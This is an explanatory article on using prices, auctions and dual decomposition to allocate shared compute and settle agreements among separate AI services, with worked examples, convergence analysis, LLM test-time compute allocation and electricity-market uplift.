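# Price signals and dual decomposition as coordination without a central integrator

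## What must separate AI services settle if nobody sees the whole?

Price coordination lets separate decision-makers share scarce resources when none of them knows the whole situation. Each one sees its own part of the work and the prices of the resources it shares, and decides how much to use. Economists came to the idea first, to explain how markets work. Dual decomposition, a closely related method in mathematical optimisation, solves a large problem in pieces by charging each piece for its use of shared resources and adjusting the charges until total use fits the supply. Auctions are another way to set such prices. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers can build many AI systems that each do one kind of job. Something then has to settle how much one job gives up for another, and there may be no person or program able to see all the jobs together.

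### Many services in place of one agent

A bounded AI service is an AI system that does one kind of task within set limits of scope, time and resources, and then stops. The standard example is machine translation, which takes a text in one language and returns it in another. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler built a general account of advanced AI on such services. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program, and wrote that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

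Drexler argued that very capable AI need not take the form of a single agent with goals of its own. People value AI systems for the tasks they do, and no one task requires every competence. General intelligence adds the ability to gain new competences. But developing a new AI system consists of tasks such as design, training and testing, and a bounded service could do each of them. A large enough collection of services, including ones that build further services, would then cover whatever a general agent could do, although no single service need be general. Part of the appeal is safety, because a system with a short-term task gains nothing by acquiring resources for use after the task ends.

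Separate services still need coordinating, and Drexler treated this as another service. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some providers specialise in coordinating the rest. A coordinator need not know much of what the specialists know. Running a chemical plant takes organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, but managing across these fields requires knowledge that overlaps only a little with theirs. In a passage on automated medical research, allocating resources is also a manager's task, and it involves comparing rival proposals on their technical merits and on their costs and benefits to people.

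These passages supply a coordinator but no rule for weighing an hour spent on one task against an hour spent on another. The nearest thing to such a rule comes in a discussion of training. Developers can count the cost of computing against a system while they optimise it, and Drexler noted that they may set the weight of that cost to shape the system, regardless of the real cost. This weight is effectively a price, but a developer applies it to a single system before the system goes to work. Elsewhere Drexler pointed out that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and that rational agents who interact can reach an outcome even when all of them would prefer another. He meant this as reassurance, since such a collection hardly amounts to one agent with a plan, but it is a difficulty for anyone who wants a shared budget spent well.

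Drexler revisited the model in 2023, after the arrival of large language models. Drexler thought the abstract picture had held up well, but the technology had developed in an unexpected way, with one general model able to translate, summarise and write code instead of a specialised system for each job. Developers still fit such models to particular roles, through further training or instructions, because that makes them cheaper and more reliable. Even so, Drexler conceded that general agents looked easier to achieve than before.

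A more far-reaching objection from that time is that most services will be built on a few base models, made by a few firms, and will inherit their faults. Training a separate model for every task is wasteful if one expensive model can be adapted to almost any of them with little further training. This seems right, and it matters for who controls the services, but it changes the coordination problem much less. Three copies of one model, set to translate, test and forecast, still work from different files and need time on the same machines.

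### Twelve hours a night

Suppose a company runs three services every night. One translates its documents, one tests its software and one forecasts its sales. Between them they have 12 hours of compute, meaning time on the company's computers. The value of *x* hours is ln(*x*) to translation, 2 ln(*x*) to testing and 3 ln(*x*) to forecasting. Here ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps rising but ever more slowly: going from one hour to two adds as much as going from four to eight. (Close to zero hours it falls without limit, so in this example every service needs some time every night.)

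An employee who did all three jobs would trade them off without much thought, putting off the translations if a risky software release was due in the morning. When the work is split among three services, each may do its own part very well, but that judgement is no longer anyone's job. The translation service has no information about the untested release, and the testing service has none about the customer waiting for a manual. Because each service stops when its task is done, neither can detect that testing has fallen short every night this week.

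It does not help to ask the services how much compute they could use. The logarithm never stops rising, so each would truthfully answer that it could use all 12 hours. An equal split looks fair and is easy to administer:

| Service | Value of 4 hours | Gain from a fifth hour | Loss from giving up the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Testing | 2.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Forecasting | 4.16 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

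The first column of figures adds up to 8.32, the *total value* of everything the separate parts achieve, measured on one scale. The other two columns show *marginal value*, the difference that a little more or a little less makes. Moving one hour from translation to forecasting loses the company 0.29 and gains it 0.67, so the equal split was not the best plan. No service could have found this out alone, because the comparison needs figures from two of them. The arithmetic also depends on an earlier judgement, because whoever chose the multipliers 1, 2 and 3 decided how much a good forecast is worth relative to a good translation.

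Each service's own part, with the information that belongs to it, is a *subproblem*. Without the 12-hour limit, the company could solve the three subproblems separately. That limit is a *coupling constraint*, a limit or an agreement that ties subproblems together. An agreement can be as binding as a budget. If the testing service reads files that the translation service writes, the two must use the same format, even if different formats would suit them best.

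An *integrator* is a person or program that sees all the parts and decides the tradeoffs between them. An integrator's job would be easy here because there are only three short formulas to read. It gets harder when there are thousands of services, when their values change hourly, or when they belong to different companies that keep their formulas private. The proposed substitute is a *price* per hour of compute that is the same for every service. Each service then only has to decide whether one more hour is worth at least that price, and the translation service can do this from its own formula, without any information about the forecasting service. Someone still has to find the price at which the hours the services choose add up to 12. An *auction* is one way to search for it, in which the services submit bids and a fixed rule turns the bids into an allocation and payments.

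Prices coordinate the services only in their use of resources that are priced. Suppose nobody charges for traffic on the company's network, and the testing service sends so much that it slows the other two services. The slowdown is an *externality*, an effect on others that no price makes the responsible party take into account. The testing service could respond perfectly to the price of compute and still cause the slowdown every night.

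### Prices as arithmetic, prices as trade

If the company in the example owns all three services and has built them to report their values truthfully, the price is just a tool for calculation. No money needs to change hands, and the company can discard the price in the morning. The important questions are whether the calculation finds the best plan and how quickly.

If three different firms own the services, or the company rewards each service's developers only for that service's results, the price becomes a term of trade between parties with their own interests. The forecasting service's owner could report a value of 6 ln(*x*) instead of 3 ln(*x*) and get hours that testing would have used better. Whoever runs the system has to work out why owners would report truthfully, who keeps the payments, and what happens to a service with little to spend. These questions remain even with a proof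 that prices find the best plan when services are honest. Knowing what kind of AI is inside each service doesn't resolve them either, since three copies of the same model can work for one owner or for three.

### Early markets made of software

Three decades before Drexler's services report, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. The traders would be software "objects", which could be anything from a small routine to a large running database. Owners would charge objects for storage and processor time. The objects would pass those costs on to whomever they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, until a human user pays.

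Miller and Drexler began with an existing practice. Programmers gave each part of a large program a private space that other parts could not touch, so that one part could not corrupt another's data. Miller and Drexler saw this as a reinvention of property rights. But the operating system still allocated machine time by fixed general rules, which could not account for what a particular job was worth at a particular moment. With prices, each part would need only a local rule to sell its product for more than its inputs cost. Following that rule adds to overall value if prices reflect what the rest of the system gives up. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Miller and Drexler acknowledged that nobody had yet built such a system.

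Miller and Drexler also saw that their prices could be real payments, when different people own the machines and programs, or an internal currency, when the final user owns everything. An internal currency takes some computing to run, but they hoped it would provide useful information. They still expected some central direction. Every transaction requires bargaining and bookkeeping, and for small enough objects this overhead exceeds any gain from trade, so they predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like business firms in the human economy.

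A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), proposes auctioning processor time slice by slice. A program that is not running cannot raise its bid, so one that bids too low would never run. The paper therefore has each waiting bid rise automatically at a rate the program chooses in advance. An urgent job can start with a high bid or a fast rate of increase, and a less urgent one still gets its turn. For storage, the paper proposes charging rent. A program that nobody uses earns nothing, cannot pay, and loses its space. This clears out abandoned data even when it is scattered across the machines of companies that do not trust one another.

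Michael Wellman, a computer scientist then at a US Air Force laboratory, developed a working system called WALRAS, which runs one auction for each good. He named the approach market-oriented programming (Wellman, 1992) and gave a fuller account in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993). Each agent tells the auction for every good it has an interest in how much it would buy or sell at each possible price, assuming all other prices stay the same. The auction then computes the clearing price, at which the amount wanted equals the amount available. A new price in one auction can make an agent's bids in others out of date, so the agent revises them, and the process continues until no agent has bids left to revise. The agents need not know of one another's existence, and the auctions do not exchange information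 directly.

Wellman tried this on a small transport problem. Two shippers must each move 10 units of cargo across a network of four locations, in opposite directions. Each can split its cargo between a more direct route and a detour, and both detours use the same link. The links get congested, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. In the first version, the shippers divided the cost of each link in proportion to their use of it. Each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, and the total cost came to 1143. The cheapest possible plan costs 1136, with each shipper sending only about 2.14 units over that link. The gap is due to an externality. On the shared link, a shipper paid about 16 per unit, the average cost, but one more unit raised the link's total cost by about 28, and the other shipper paid part of the difference.

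In the second version, Wellman added a carrier for each link, which sold transport at marginal cost, the cost of the last unit. The auctions now found the plan that costs 1136. They came within 10% of the right cargo movements after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72. The saving is under 1%, on a network small enough to solve by hand, and WALRAS only simulated a distributed system on a single processor. Wellman also noted that an effective distributed algorithm for this problem already existed. The experiment is more useful as evidence about design, because the auctions worked as intended in both versions, and whether they led to the best plan depended on who owned the links and what the shippers had to pay for.

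In the second version, the shippers' combined bill rose from 1143 to 1514, and the carriers made a profit of 378, which Wellman returned to the shippers in equal shares. The refund reduced each shipper's cost from 757 to 568, slightly less than the 572 or so it had paid before. Such a refund is only bookkeeping inside one program, but real firms would have to agree to it. Wellman also programmed the carriers to take the going price as given, as though each were one of many small sellers. Each was actually the only seller on its link, and a real owner in that position could charge more.

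## How can a price stand in for a view of the whole?

Wellman's auctions found the cheapest transport plan through bids, but the underlying mathematics doesn't require bids or trade. A program can find the best way to split 12 hours of compute a night among the three services without access to their formulas. It announces a price per hour, adds up the hours the services choose at that price, and corrects the price if the total is wrong. This procedure is called dual decomposition. In the Stanford lecture slides *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Boyd credits it to Everett, Dantzig, Wolfe and Benders, who developed it between 1960 and 1965.

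### Splitting the problem

Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ for the hours that go to translation, testing and forecasting, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃ for the value each service gets from its hours, and *C* for the hours available. The joint problem is:

maximise *U*₁(*x*₁) + *U*₂(*x*₂) + *U*₃(*x*₃), subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ *C*

Only the limit ties the services together. The trick is to drop it and charge for breaking it instead. Let *p* be a price per hour, zero or more. The *Lagrangian*, which takes its name from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is the total value minus a charge of *p* for every hour used beyond *C*:

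*L* = *U*₁(*x*₁) + *U*₂(*x*₂) + *U*₃(*x*₃) − *p*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *C*)

If the services use fewer than *C* hours, the charge becomes a credit. Multiplying out the last bracket and regrouping gives:

*L* = [*U*₁(*x*₁) − *p x*₁] + [*U*₂(*x*₂) − *p x*₂] + [*U*₃(*x*₃) − *p x*₃] + *p C*

Each square bracket now contains only one service's hours, and the final term doesn't depend on any service's choice. At a given price, we can therefore maximize *L* by maximizing each bracket separately. The translation service needs only its own formula and the price to choose its hours.

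This altered problem has the same answer as the original at any price where the hours the services choose add up to exactly *C*. Any plan within the limit incurs no charge and may earn a credit, so its *L* is at least as large as its total value. The largest *L* the services can reach at a given price is therefore an upper bound on the total value of every permitted plan. When the chosen hours add up to *C*, the charge is zero and the value of the services' plan equals that upper bound, so no permitted plan has a higher value.

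This argument holds for value formulas of any shape. It shows that if a price clears, it is the right one, but not that such a price exists. There may be none when tasks cannot be divided.

In the example, translation chooses *x* to maximise ln(*x*) − *p x*. One more hour is worth about 1/*x*, so translation adds time until 1/*x* falls to *p*, at *x* = 1/*p*. By the same reasoning, testing demands 2/*p* hours and forecasting 3/*p*. Total demand is 6/*p*, which equals 12 when the price is 0.5. The split is then 2, 4 and 6 hours, with a total value of 8.84, compared with 8.32 for the equal split.

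At that split, an extra hour is worth 1/2 to translation, 2/4 to testing and 3/6 to forecasting. These all equal 0.5, so moving a little time from one service to another gains nothing. With a price, each service only has to compare what an hour is worth to it with the price, which represents what an hour is worth elsewhere.

The same 0.5 is also the *shadow price* of compute, or its Lagrange multiplier, for the company as a whole. This is the rate at which total value rises as the compute limit is relaxed. A thirteenth hour would raise the total by 0.48, slightly less than 0.5, because each service gains less from additional time as it gets more. The company should rent that hour if the rent is below 0.48 on the same scale of value.

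### Finding the price

Anyone who has the three formulas can compute 0.5 directly, but such a person would be an integrator. The *price-setter*, whatever adjusts the prices, can manage with much less. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, give the standard rule, which for this example becomes:

new price = old price + step × (hours demanded − 12), or zero if that comes out negative

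The price rises when the services demand more than is available and falls when they demand less. The price-setter chooses the step size for these changes in advance. Tibshirani, in *Dual Decomposition*, describes each round as a broadcast followed by a gathering. The price goes out to all the solvers, which work in parallel and send back their intended use. Economists have long called this kind of price adjustment *tâtonnement*, French for "groping".

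Starting from a price of 1 with a step of 0.05, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Price | Translation | Testing | Forecasting | Total hours | Upper bound on total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 10.68 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 8.57 | 9.22 |
| 3 | 0.529 | 1.89 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 11.35 | 8.85 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 2.02 | 4.03 | 6.05 | 12.09 | 8.84 |
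| 5 | 0.501 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 5.99 | 11.98 | 8.84 |

The last column is the bound from the derivation. If the services report the value they expect along with their hours, the price-setter can compute this bound in every round and tell how far a plan might be from the best one. After round 3, for instance, it can be sure that no plan is worth more than 8.85.

In round 4 the services demand more time than is available. This is normal, but it means the company cannot carry out every intermediate plan as it stands. It can wait for the process to settle before anyone starts work, or scale the demands down to fit. Scaling gives the best plan immediately in this example because the three demands are in the ratio 1:2:3 at every price. With other value formulas, scaling gives only a reasonable guess.

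The price settles only if the step is small enough. With a step of 0.1, the price goes from 1 to 0.4, then to 0.7, then to 0.357, and eventually alternates between about 0.355 and 0.845. The services then demand 16.9 hours in one round and 7.1 in the next, indefinitely. This happens because, near the clearing price, total demand changes by about 24 hours for each unit of price. If the price is too high by a small error *e*, about 24*e* hours go undemanded, and the rule cuts the price by the step times 24*e*. The new error is therefore (1 − 24 × step) times the old one. With a step of 0.05, that factor is −0.2, so the price overshoots slightly and closes in quickly. With a step of 0.1, it is −1.4, and the error grows. The price settles only if the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a step below 1/12.

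That figure depends on how strongly the services respond to price, and a price-setter without their formulas does not know it in advance. Boyd and colleagues note that when demand changes smoothly with price, any small enough constant step works, but a very small one makes progress slow. The usual precaution is to shrink the step each round, slowly enough that the sum of the steps grows without limit. With steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, the prices in the example go 1, 0.4, 0.55, 0.514, 0.506. Researchers are still studying how to choose the step rule, and a recent example is *Effective Dual Subgradient Methods Through Sequential Subgradient-Aligned Rays* (2026).

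Boyd and colleagues also describe the opposite arrangement, *primal decomposition*, in which a coordinator hands out quantities and the solvers report marginal values. If each service started with four hours, the services would report 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the coordinator would shift time from translation to forecasting until the values matched. Every intermediate plan stays within the 12 hours, which is an advantage if work has to start before the search is over. But the coordinator must set an amount for each service, whereas a price-setter announces one price to all of them.

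When there are several shared resources, each has its own price. Boyd and colleagues give an example of a network with 10 streams of traffic and 12 links, where each stream uses three or four links. The price for a stream is the sum of the prices of the links on its route. The stream's value is the logarithm of its rate, so its best rate is 1 divided by that sum, just as the demand from translation is 1/*p* hours. Each link adjusts its price using only the traffic that passes over it, and no step of the calculation needs information about the whole network. A company could charge for traffic on its own network in the same way, which would give the testing service a reason to send less.

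### One price, two possible causes

Suppose a large contract makes good sales forecasts more valuable, and forecasting's weight rises from 3 to 5. The services now demand 8/*p* hours in total, so the clearing price rises to 0.667. Translation drops from 2 hours to 1.5 and testing from 4 to 3, though neither has received any information about the contract. Forecasting takes up the 1.5 hours they release.

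Translation and testing would have made the same choices if a quarter of the company's machines had failed. With the old weights and only 9 hours available, the clearing price is again 0.667, and the right amounts for them are again 1.5 and 3. The two events are otherwise unrelated, but both make an hour of compute more valuable elsewhere, and that is the only information about the rest of the company that either service needs to choose its hours.

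This works because the joint problem was a sum of separate values with one shared limit. If better forecasts made some of the translations unnecessary, the value of translation would also depend on forecasting's hours, and *L* would no longer split into one bracket per service. A price on compute would not reflect that dependence, so the company would have to represent it explicitly as something the two services share, and put a price on that too.

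### Charging for disagreement

Prices can also settle matters that require agreement, such as when translation hands its files to testing. Suppose translation prefers to hand over eight hours into the night, and a handover at hour *t* costs it (*t* − 8)². Testing prefers hour 5, and its cost is 2(*t* − 5)². Splitting the difference at hour 6.5 would cost 6.75 in total, while the lowest total cost is 6, at hour 6.

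To find it without an integrator, each service keeps its own copy of the handover time and plans as though it could choose freely. A price then attaches to the copies. Translation pays *ν* for every hour in its copy, which pushes it towards an earlier time, and testing receives *ν* for every hour in its own, which pushes it towards a later one. After each round the price rises by the gap between the copies, multiplied by a step, which here is 1:

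| Price | Translation's copy | Testing's copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.00 | 6.50 | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| 3.75 | 6.13 | 5.94 | 0.19 |
| 3.94 | 6.03 | 5.98 | 0.05 |

The price approaches 4 and both copies approach 6. Once the copies match, translation pays as much as testing receives, so the charges cancel and the total cost is the sum of the two services' real costs. Unlike the price of compute, this price can be negative. If the later time had suited testing instead of translation, testing would have paid translation.

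The two uses of prices are more alike than they look. Boyd points out in *Decomposition Methods* that any coupling between subproblems can be rewritten as a requirement that copies be equal. Boyd and colleagues apply this to designing a large electrical circuit made of smaller ones. Each subcircuit's designer can choose the electrical conditions at its boundary, but pays a price that reflects the effect on its neighbours, and the prices change until the neighbouring designs fit together. For bounded AI services, the boundary could be a file format, a deadline or an estimate that two services both rely on.

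Researchers in language processing used the method heavily before large language models. Rush and Collins's *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference* (2014) explains it with two programs that analyse the same sentence. A parser builds a tree of the sentence's grammatical structure. A tagger labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using the labels of neighbouring words. The parser's tree also implies a label for each word, and the aim is to find the tree and labelling with the highest combined score among those that agree.

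A single program can do both the parsing and the tagging, but it must track neighbouring labels throughout the tree. For a tagger that uses three labels at a time, this multiplies the parser's work by the sixth power of the number of labels, or 15,625 with five labels. Dual decomposition runs the existing parser and tagger side by side, with a price for every combination of word and label. This adds the tagger's running time to the parser's instead of multiplying it, although both programs must run again in each round.

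Rush and Collins trace a run on the sentence "United flies some large jet". In the first round the parser labels "United" an adjective, "flies" a noun and "jet" a verb, while the tagger labels the same words noun, verb and noun. The prices change by 1 wherever the two differ, so the parser now loses a point for calling "jet" a verb and the tagger gains one. In the second round the programs swap labels for the first two words, and the update cancels the earlier charges there. In the third round all the labels match. The search can then stop because, as argued earlier, the charges cancel once the copies agree, so the score equals the upper bound and no other analysis of the sentence can score higher.

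In experiments from 2010 that combined a parser and a tagger in this way, the programs reached agreement on over 99% of sentences, and on over 94% within ten rounds. A pairing of two different kinds of parser did almost as well. These are good results for a method that doesn't guarantee agreement. With suitable steps the prices always settle, but the copies may still differ, as they did on the remaining sentences. Both programs were also exact solvers, guaranteed to find their own best answers at any prices, whereas a language model asked for the best plan at a given price may not find it.

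### Adding a penalty

According to Boyd's slides, dual decomposition works "with lots of assumptions" and is often slow. One remedy is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds to the price a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. In the compute example, this would be the square of (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 12). The penalty makes the search far more stable, but the problem no longer splits into one part per service. The expanded square contains terms such as *x*₁ times *x*₂, so translation's best choice depends on testing's hours.

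The *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), proposed in 1976, restores the separation by holding the other parts fixed while each part moves. In the version for shared variables, each solver chooses its copy of the variables by weighing its own costs, its price, and a squared penalty for moving away from the latest average of all the copies. A coordinator then averages the new copies, and each solver's price changes in proportion to the gap between its copy and that average. If the costs are convex (roughly, if each further move away from a solver's lowest-cost choice adds at least as much cost as the move before), then under mild conditions the copies converge and the total cost approaches the minimum. Tibshirani notes that this holds for any positive penalty weight, so the price-setter does not have to keep its step below an unknown limit, although a badly chosen weight still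 slows the search.

A similar version exists for shared resources. Boyd interprets its penalty as taking into account what each agent had already committed to. In the compute example, the oscillating price made translation jump between 1.2 and 2.8 hours between rounds, and a penalty on large changes of plan would discourage that. Boyd illustrates the method with a small power grid of ten devices, including generators, a battery and an electric car. Each device plans its own use or output over the day, and the prices and penalties drive the imbalance between supply and demand towards zero.

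Some recent systems put language models into this loop. In *SOLID* (2025), a coordinator sends the current plan and a set of prices to a conventional optimisation program and to a language model. Each proposes decisions based on those prices and a penalty for straying from the plan, and the coordinator combines the proposals and repeats the process. The convergence results for ADMM assume that costs are convex and that each solver finds its own best answer, but a language model's proposals may not satisfy either assumption.

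*OptiLoop* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Its agents are optimisation programs written by a language model, and it tests and repairs each one inside a fixed ADMM-style loop. A program can produce a sensible plan on its own and still respond wrongly to a price, so it counts as correct only if it behaves properly as prices change. That seems the right standard for any service in such a system, because if a service used more of a resource when its price rose, the update rule would push the price further from the right value in every round.

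### One price for reasoning

The shadow price of compute now has a direct use in language models. A model can often answer a hard question better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts, but the operator's compute budget is limited, and extra effort is wasted on questions the model gets right at once or will never get right. Each question is a subproblem, and the compute budget is the coupling constraint.

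In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and take the majority answer. At a price *λ* per attempt, each question gets the number of attempts that maximises its chance of a correct answer minus *λ* times that number. Average use never rises as the price rises, so they can find the right price by repeatedly halving a range. They try the middle price, check whether average use is too high or too low, and keep the half that contains the right price. This avoids having to choose a step size, but it works only when there is a single price to find.

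In tests of three models on 200 competition mathematics questions, the price for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.057 when the budget allowed an average of 1.5 attempts per question, 0.021 for 2 attempts and 0.008 for 3. At a price of 0.057, an extra attempt was worth making only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by nearly six percentage points. Even with an average of 3, 69% of questions got a single attempt, while 7% got 16. Most of the extra attempts went to questions of medium difficulty. On an easier set of school problems, the model could make use of only about 1.8 attempts per question on average, so with a budget of 2 the price was zero, as the update rule requires when a resource is not scarce.

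Finding the right number of attempts this way requires knowing how each question responds to extra effort, which an operator cannot know in advance for a new one. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict the price-based choice from easily computed features of the question, such as its length and wording. With an average budget of 3 attempts, the classifier raised accuracy over a uniform policy from 51.7% to 57.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 49.1% to 55.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, a relative gain of 12.8%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the uniform policy could not make exactly 3 attempts and made 2, and a majority vote between two answers is no better than one answer. A random mix of effort levels that used the full budget scored 53.4% and 51.5%, so choosing well added about four points.

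Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, set the price per token, the small unit of text that models read and write. In their account, reasoning on a question has no value until it passes a threshold length. Its value then rises quickly, after which more reasoning adds little or even does harm. A small model predicts the threshold for each question. Their system, CLEAR, searches, again by halving, for the single price at which total use fits the budget, and gives each question the length at which one more token is worth exactly that price. If the reasoning would be worth less than its total price at every length, CLEAR abandons the question and uses the tokens on others.

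The gains were large when tokens were very scarce. With an average of 256 tokens per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 3.0% of a balanced mix of questions correctly under equal limits and 14.6% under CLEAR. On a mostly easy mix, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 33.0%. With 2,048 tokens per question, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on the balanced mix and did not change on the mostly easy one. On three sets of programming tasks, a related model gained between 3.6 and 6.5 points.

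Much of this improvement came from giving up on hard questions, which does not require an exact price. A cruder rule that admitted questions in order of predicted length until the budget ran out scored 14.2% on the balanced mix, almost as much as CLEAR. On a larger model, Qwen3-30B, CLEAR beat equal limits by at most 2.4 points. With 4,096 tokens per question, dividing tokens in proportion to predicted length did slightly better than CLEAR on all four mixes. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the gains may differ in size on current models.

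Related work varies this scheme. *CODA* (2026) also treats the multiplier as a price per token, but the price is higher for easy questions, so it controls how long the model works on each question rather than measuring a common scarcity. *ZEBRA* (2026) divides one budget among the phases of a longer job in a single calculation before any agent starts work.

In the systems of Zhai and colleagues and Wan and colleagues, one operator holds the budget, has an estimate of how every question responds to effort, and computes the price. The price lets the operator search over one number instead of choosing among all possible ways to divide the budget. But the operator still has to see all the parts, which would not be necessary if each service worked out its own demand and kept its formula private. Finding the price also took less computation than making the estimates. In the diagnostics that Zhai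 and colleagues report, the search was effectively complete within ten rounds of arithmetic, while estimating how the questions respond to extra attempts took 38,400 calls to the models.

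## When do the right prices exist, and when do they mislead?

A clearing price leads the services to the best plan, but such a price may not exist. It is guaranteed to exist if returns diminish, the limits are convex, and at least one permitted plan leaves some of the shared resource unused (a feasible interior point).

### What each condition does

Write *V*(*c*) for the highest total value the services can reach with *c* hours. A price *p* can lead to the best plan for *C* hours only if, for every other amount *c*:

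*V*(*c*) ≤ *V*(*C*) + *p*(*c* − *C*)

If this failed for some *c*, the services would do better at price *p* by buying or giving up hours until they had *c*. On a graph, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope *p* that touches the curve *V* at *C* and never passes below it. In the compute example, the slope is the shadow price of 0.5.

Such a line exists if the curve never bends upwards, which follows from diminishing returns and convex limits. Limits are convex if any mix of two permitted plans is also permitted. For example, averaging each service's amounts in the best plans for 8 and 16 hours gives a 12-hour plan, which convex limits permit. Diminishing returns make this plan worth at least the average of the two totals, so *V*(12) is at least the average of *V*(8) and *V*(16). The same holds for any other pair. The argument fails if a job cannot be split, because half a job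 is not a permitted plan. It also fails if a task is worth nothing until it passes a threshold, as Wan and colleagues assume of a model's reasoning.

The interior point keeps the price finite. If some plan worth *W* leaves *s* hours unused, the price cannot exceed (*V*(*C*) − *W*)/*s*, because at any higher price the credit for unused hours would make that plan look better than the best one. Giving each service three hours is worth 6.59 and leaves three hours unused, so the price of compute is at most 0.75. The condition fails, for example, on a night with no hours to allocate. A service whose value is the square root of its hours then demands 1/(4*p*²) hours at price *p*, which is more than zero however high the price goes. Real budgets are rarely this tight, so this condition causes the least trouble in practice.

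When the conditions hold, the method also tolerates some error. *On the Primal Feasibility in Dual Decomposition Methods* (Abeynanda, Weeraddana and colleagues, 2021) studies solvers that must agree on shared variables but whose answers reach the price update slightly distorted. If costs are strictly convex and the distortions stay within a bound, the process still gets close to the best plan, even if the distortions don't shrink over time. How close it gets depends on their size. This is encouraging for services built on language models, although a model that sometimes misjudges badly would need a wide bound and so would get a weaker guarantee.

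### Jobs that cannot be split

Suppose 10 hours are available for three jobs, each of which must run in full or not at all:

| Job | Hours needed | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

A and B together would need 12 hours, so the best plan is to run A and C, which takes exactly 10 hours and is worth 13. No hourly price leads to this plan, because keeping B out requires a price of at least 1.33, and C is worth running only at 1 or less.

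| Hourly price | Jobs worth running | Hours demanded | Upper bound on total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | none | 0 | 16.00 |
| 1.40 | A | 6 | 14.60 |
| 1.33 | A, and B breaks even | 6 or 12 | 14.33 |
| 1.20 | A and B | 12 | 14.60 |
| 0.90 | A, B and C | 16 | 15.60 |

The bound is lowest at a price of 1.33, where it is 14.33. This is the value of an impossible plan that runs all of A and two thirds of B. The best possible plan is worth 13, and the difference of 1.33 is the *duality gap*. *Modified convex hull pricing for fixed load power markets* (2016) points out that a price that supports the best plan exists if and only if this gap is zero.

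The usual price update never settles. With a step of 0.05, the price goes from 1.3 to 1.4, then to 1.2, then back to 1.3. The jobs demand 12 hours at 1.3, 6 at 1.4 and 12 at 1.2. Average demand is exactly 10 hours, because B runs in two rounds out of three, but no single round uses 10 hours, and C never runs. If the company carried out the one round that fits the limit, it would run A alone, get a value of 9 and leave four hours idle.

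At a price of 1.33, C's owner would pay 5.33 for hours worth 4, so a side payment of 1.33 covers the loss and can bring C in. This payment, called an *uplift* in electricity markets, equals the duality gap. *Convex Hull, IP and European Electricity Pricing* (2018) defines a participant's uplift as the most it could gain at the going price, minus what it gains under the best plan, and shows that the uplifts add up to the duality gap. In the example, A gains 1 and B gains 0 in both cases, so their uplifts are zero and the whole gap is due to C.

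### The bill for uplift

A power station may have to pay a fixed cost to start up, or be unable to run below some minimum output. For this reason, according to *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025), a uniform price generally cannot support an equilibrium in power systems, and many markets add side payments. One approach, convex hull pricing, looks for the uniform price that minimises these payments. Dual decomposition searches for the same price, which is the one that minimises the upper bound. *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016) notes that the Midcontinent ISO, a US grid operator, uses an approximation of convex hull pricing.

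PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, paid $764.8 million in uplift in 2025, up from about $270 million in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). That was only 1.0% of total billing, but more than half of the uplift fell in January, and a single generating unit received 15% of it. In January 2026 alone, uplift came to nearly $850 million, or about $10.50 per megawatt-hour of demand, according to PJM's *Market Operations Report* (2026). Indivisible power stations account for only part of this. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, has recommended since 2018 that PJM stop paying uplift to units that do not follow its instructions, but PJM has not adopted the recommendation.

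Uplift also weakens two advantages of prices. A price is the same for everyone and easy to check, whereas each unit gets a different uplift. Prices also work without anyone having to see the whole problem, but uplift depends on what each participant would gain under the best plan, so whoever pays it must already have found that plan.

It also rewards false reports. Milgrom and Watt (2025) warn in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets* that producers can gain by exaggerating their fixed costs. In the ten-hour example, C's owner could claim the job is worth 3 instead of 4. A and C would still be the best plan, and the side payment would rise from 1.33 to 2.33. By claiming C is worth almost nothing, the owner could get its four hours almost free.

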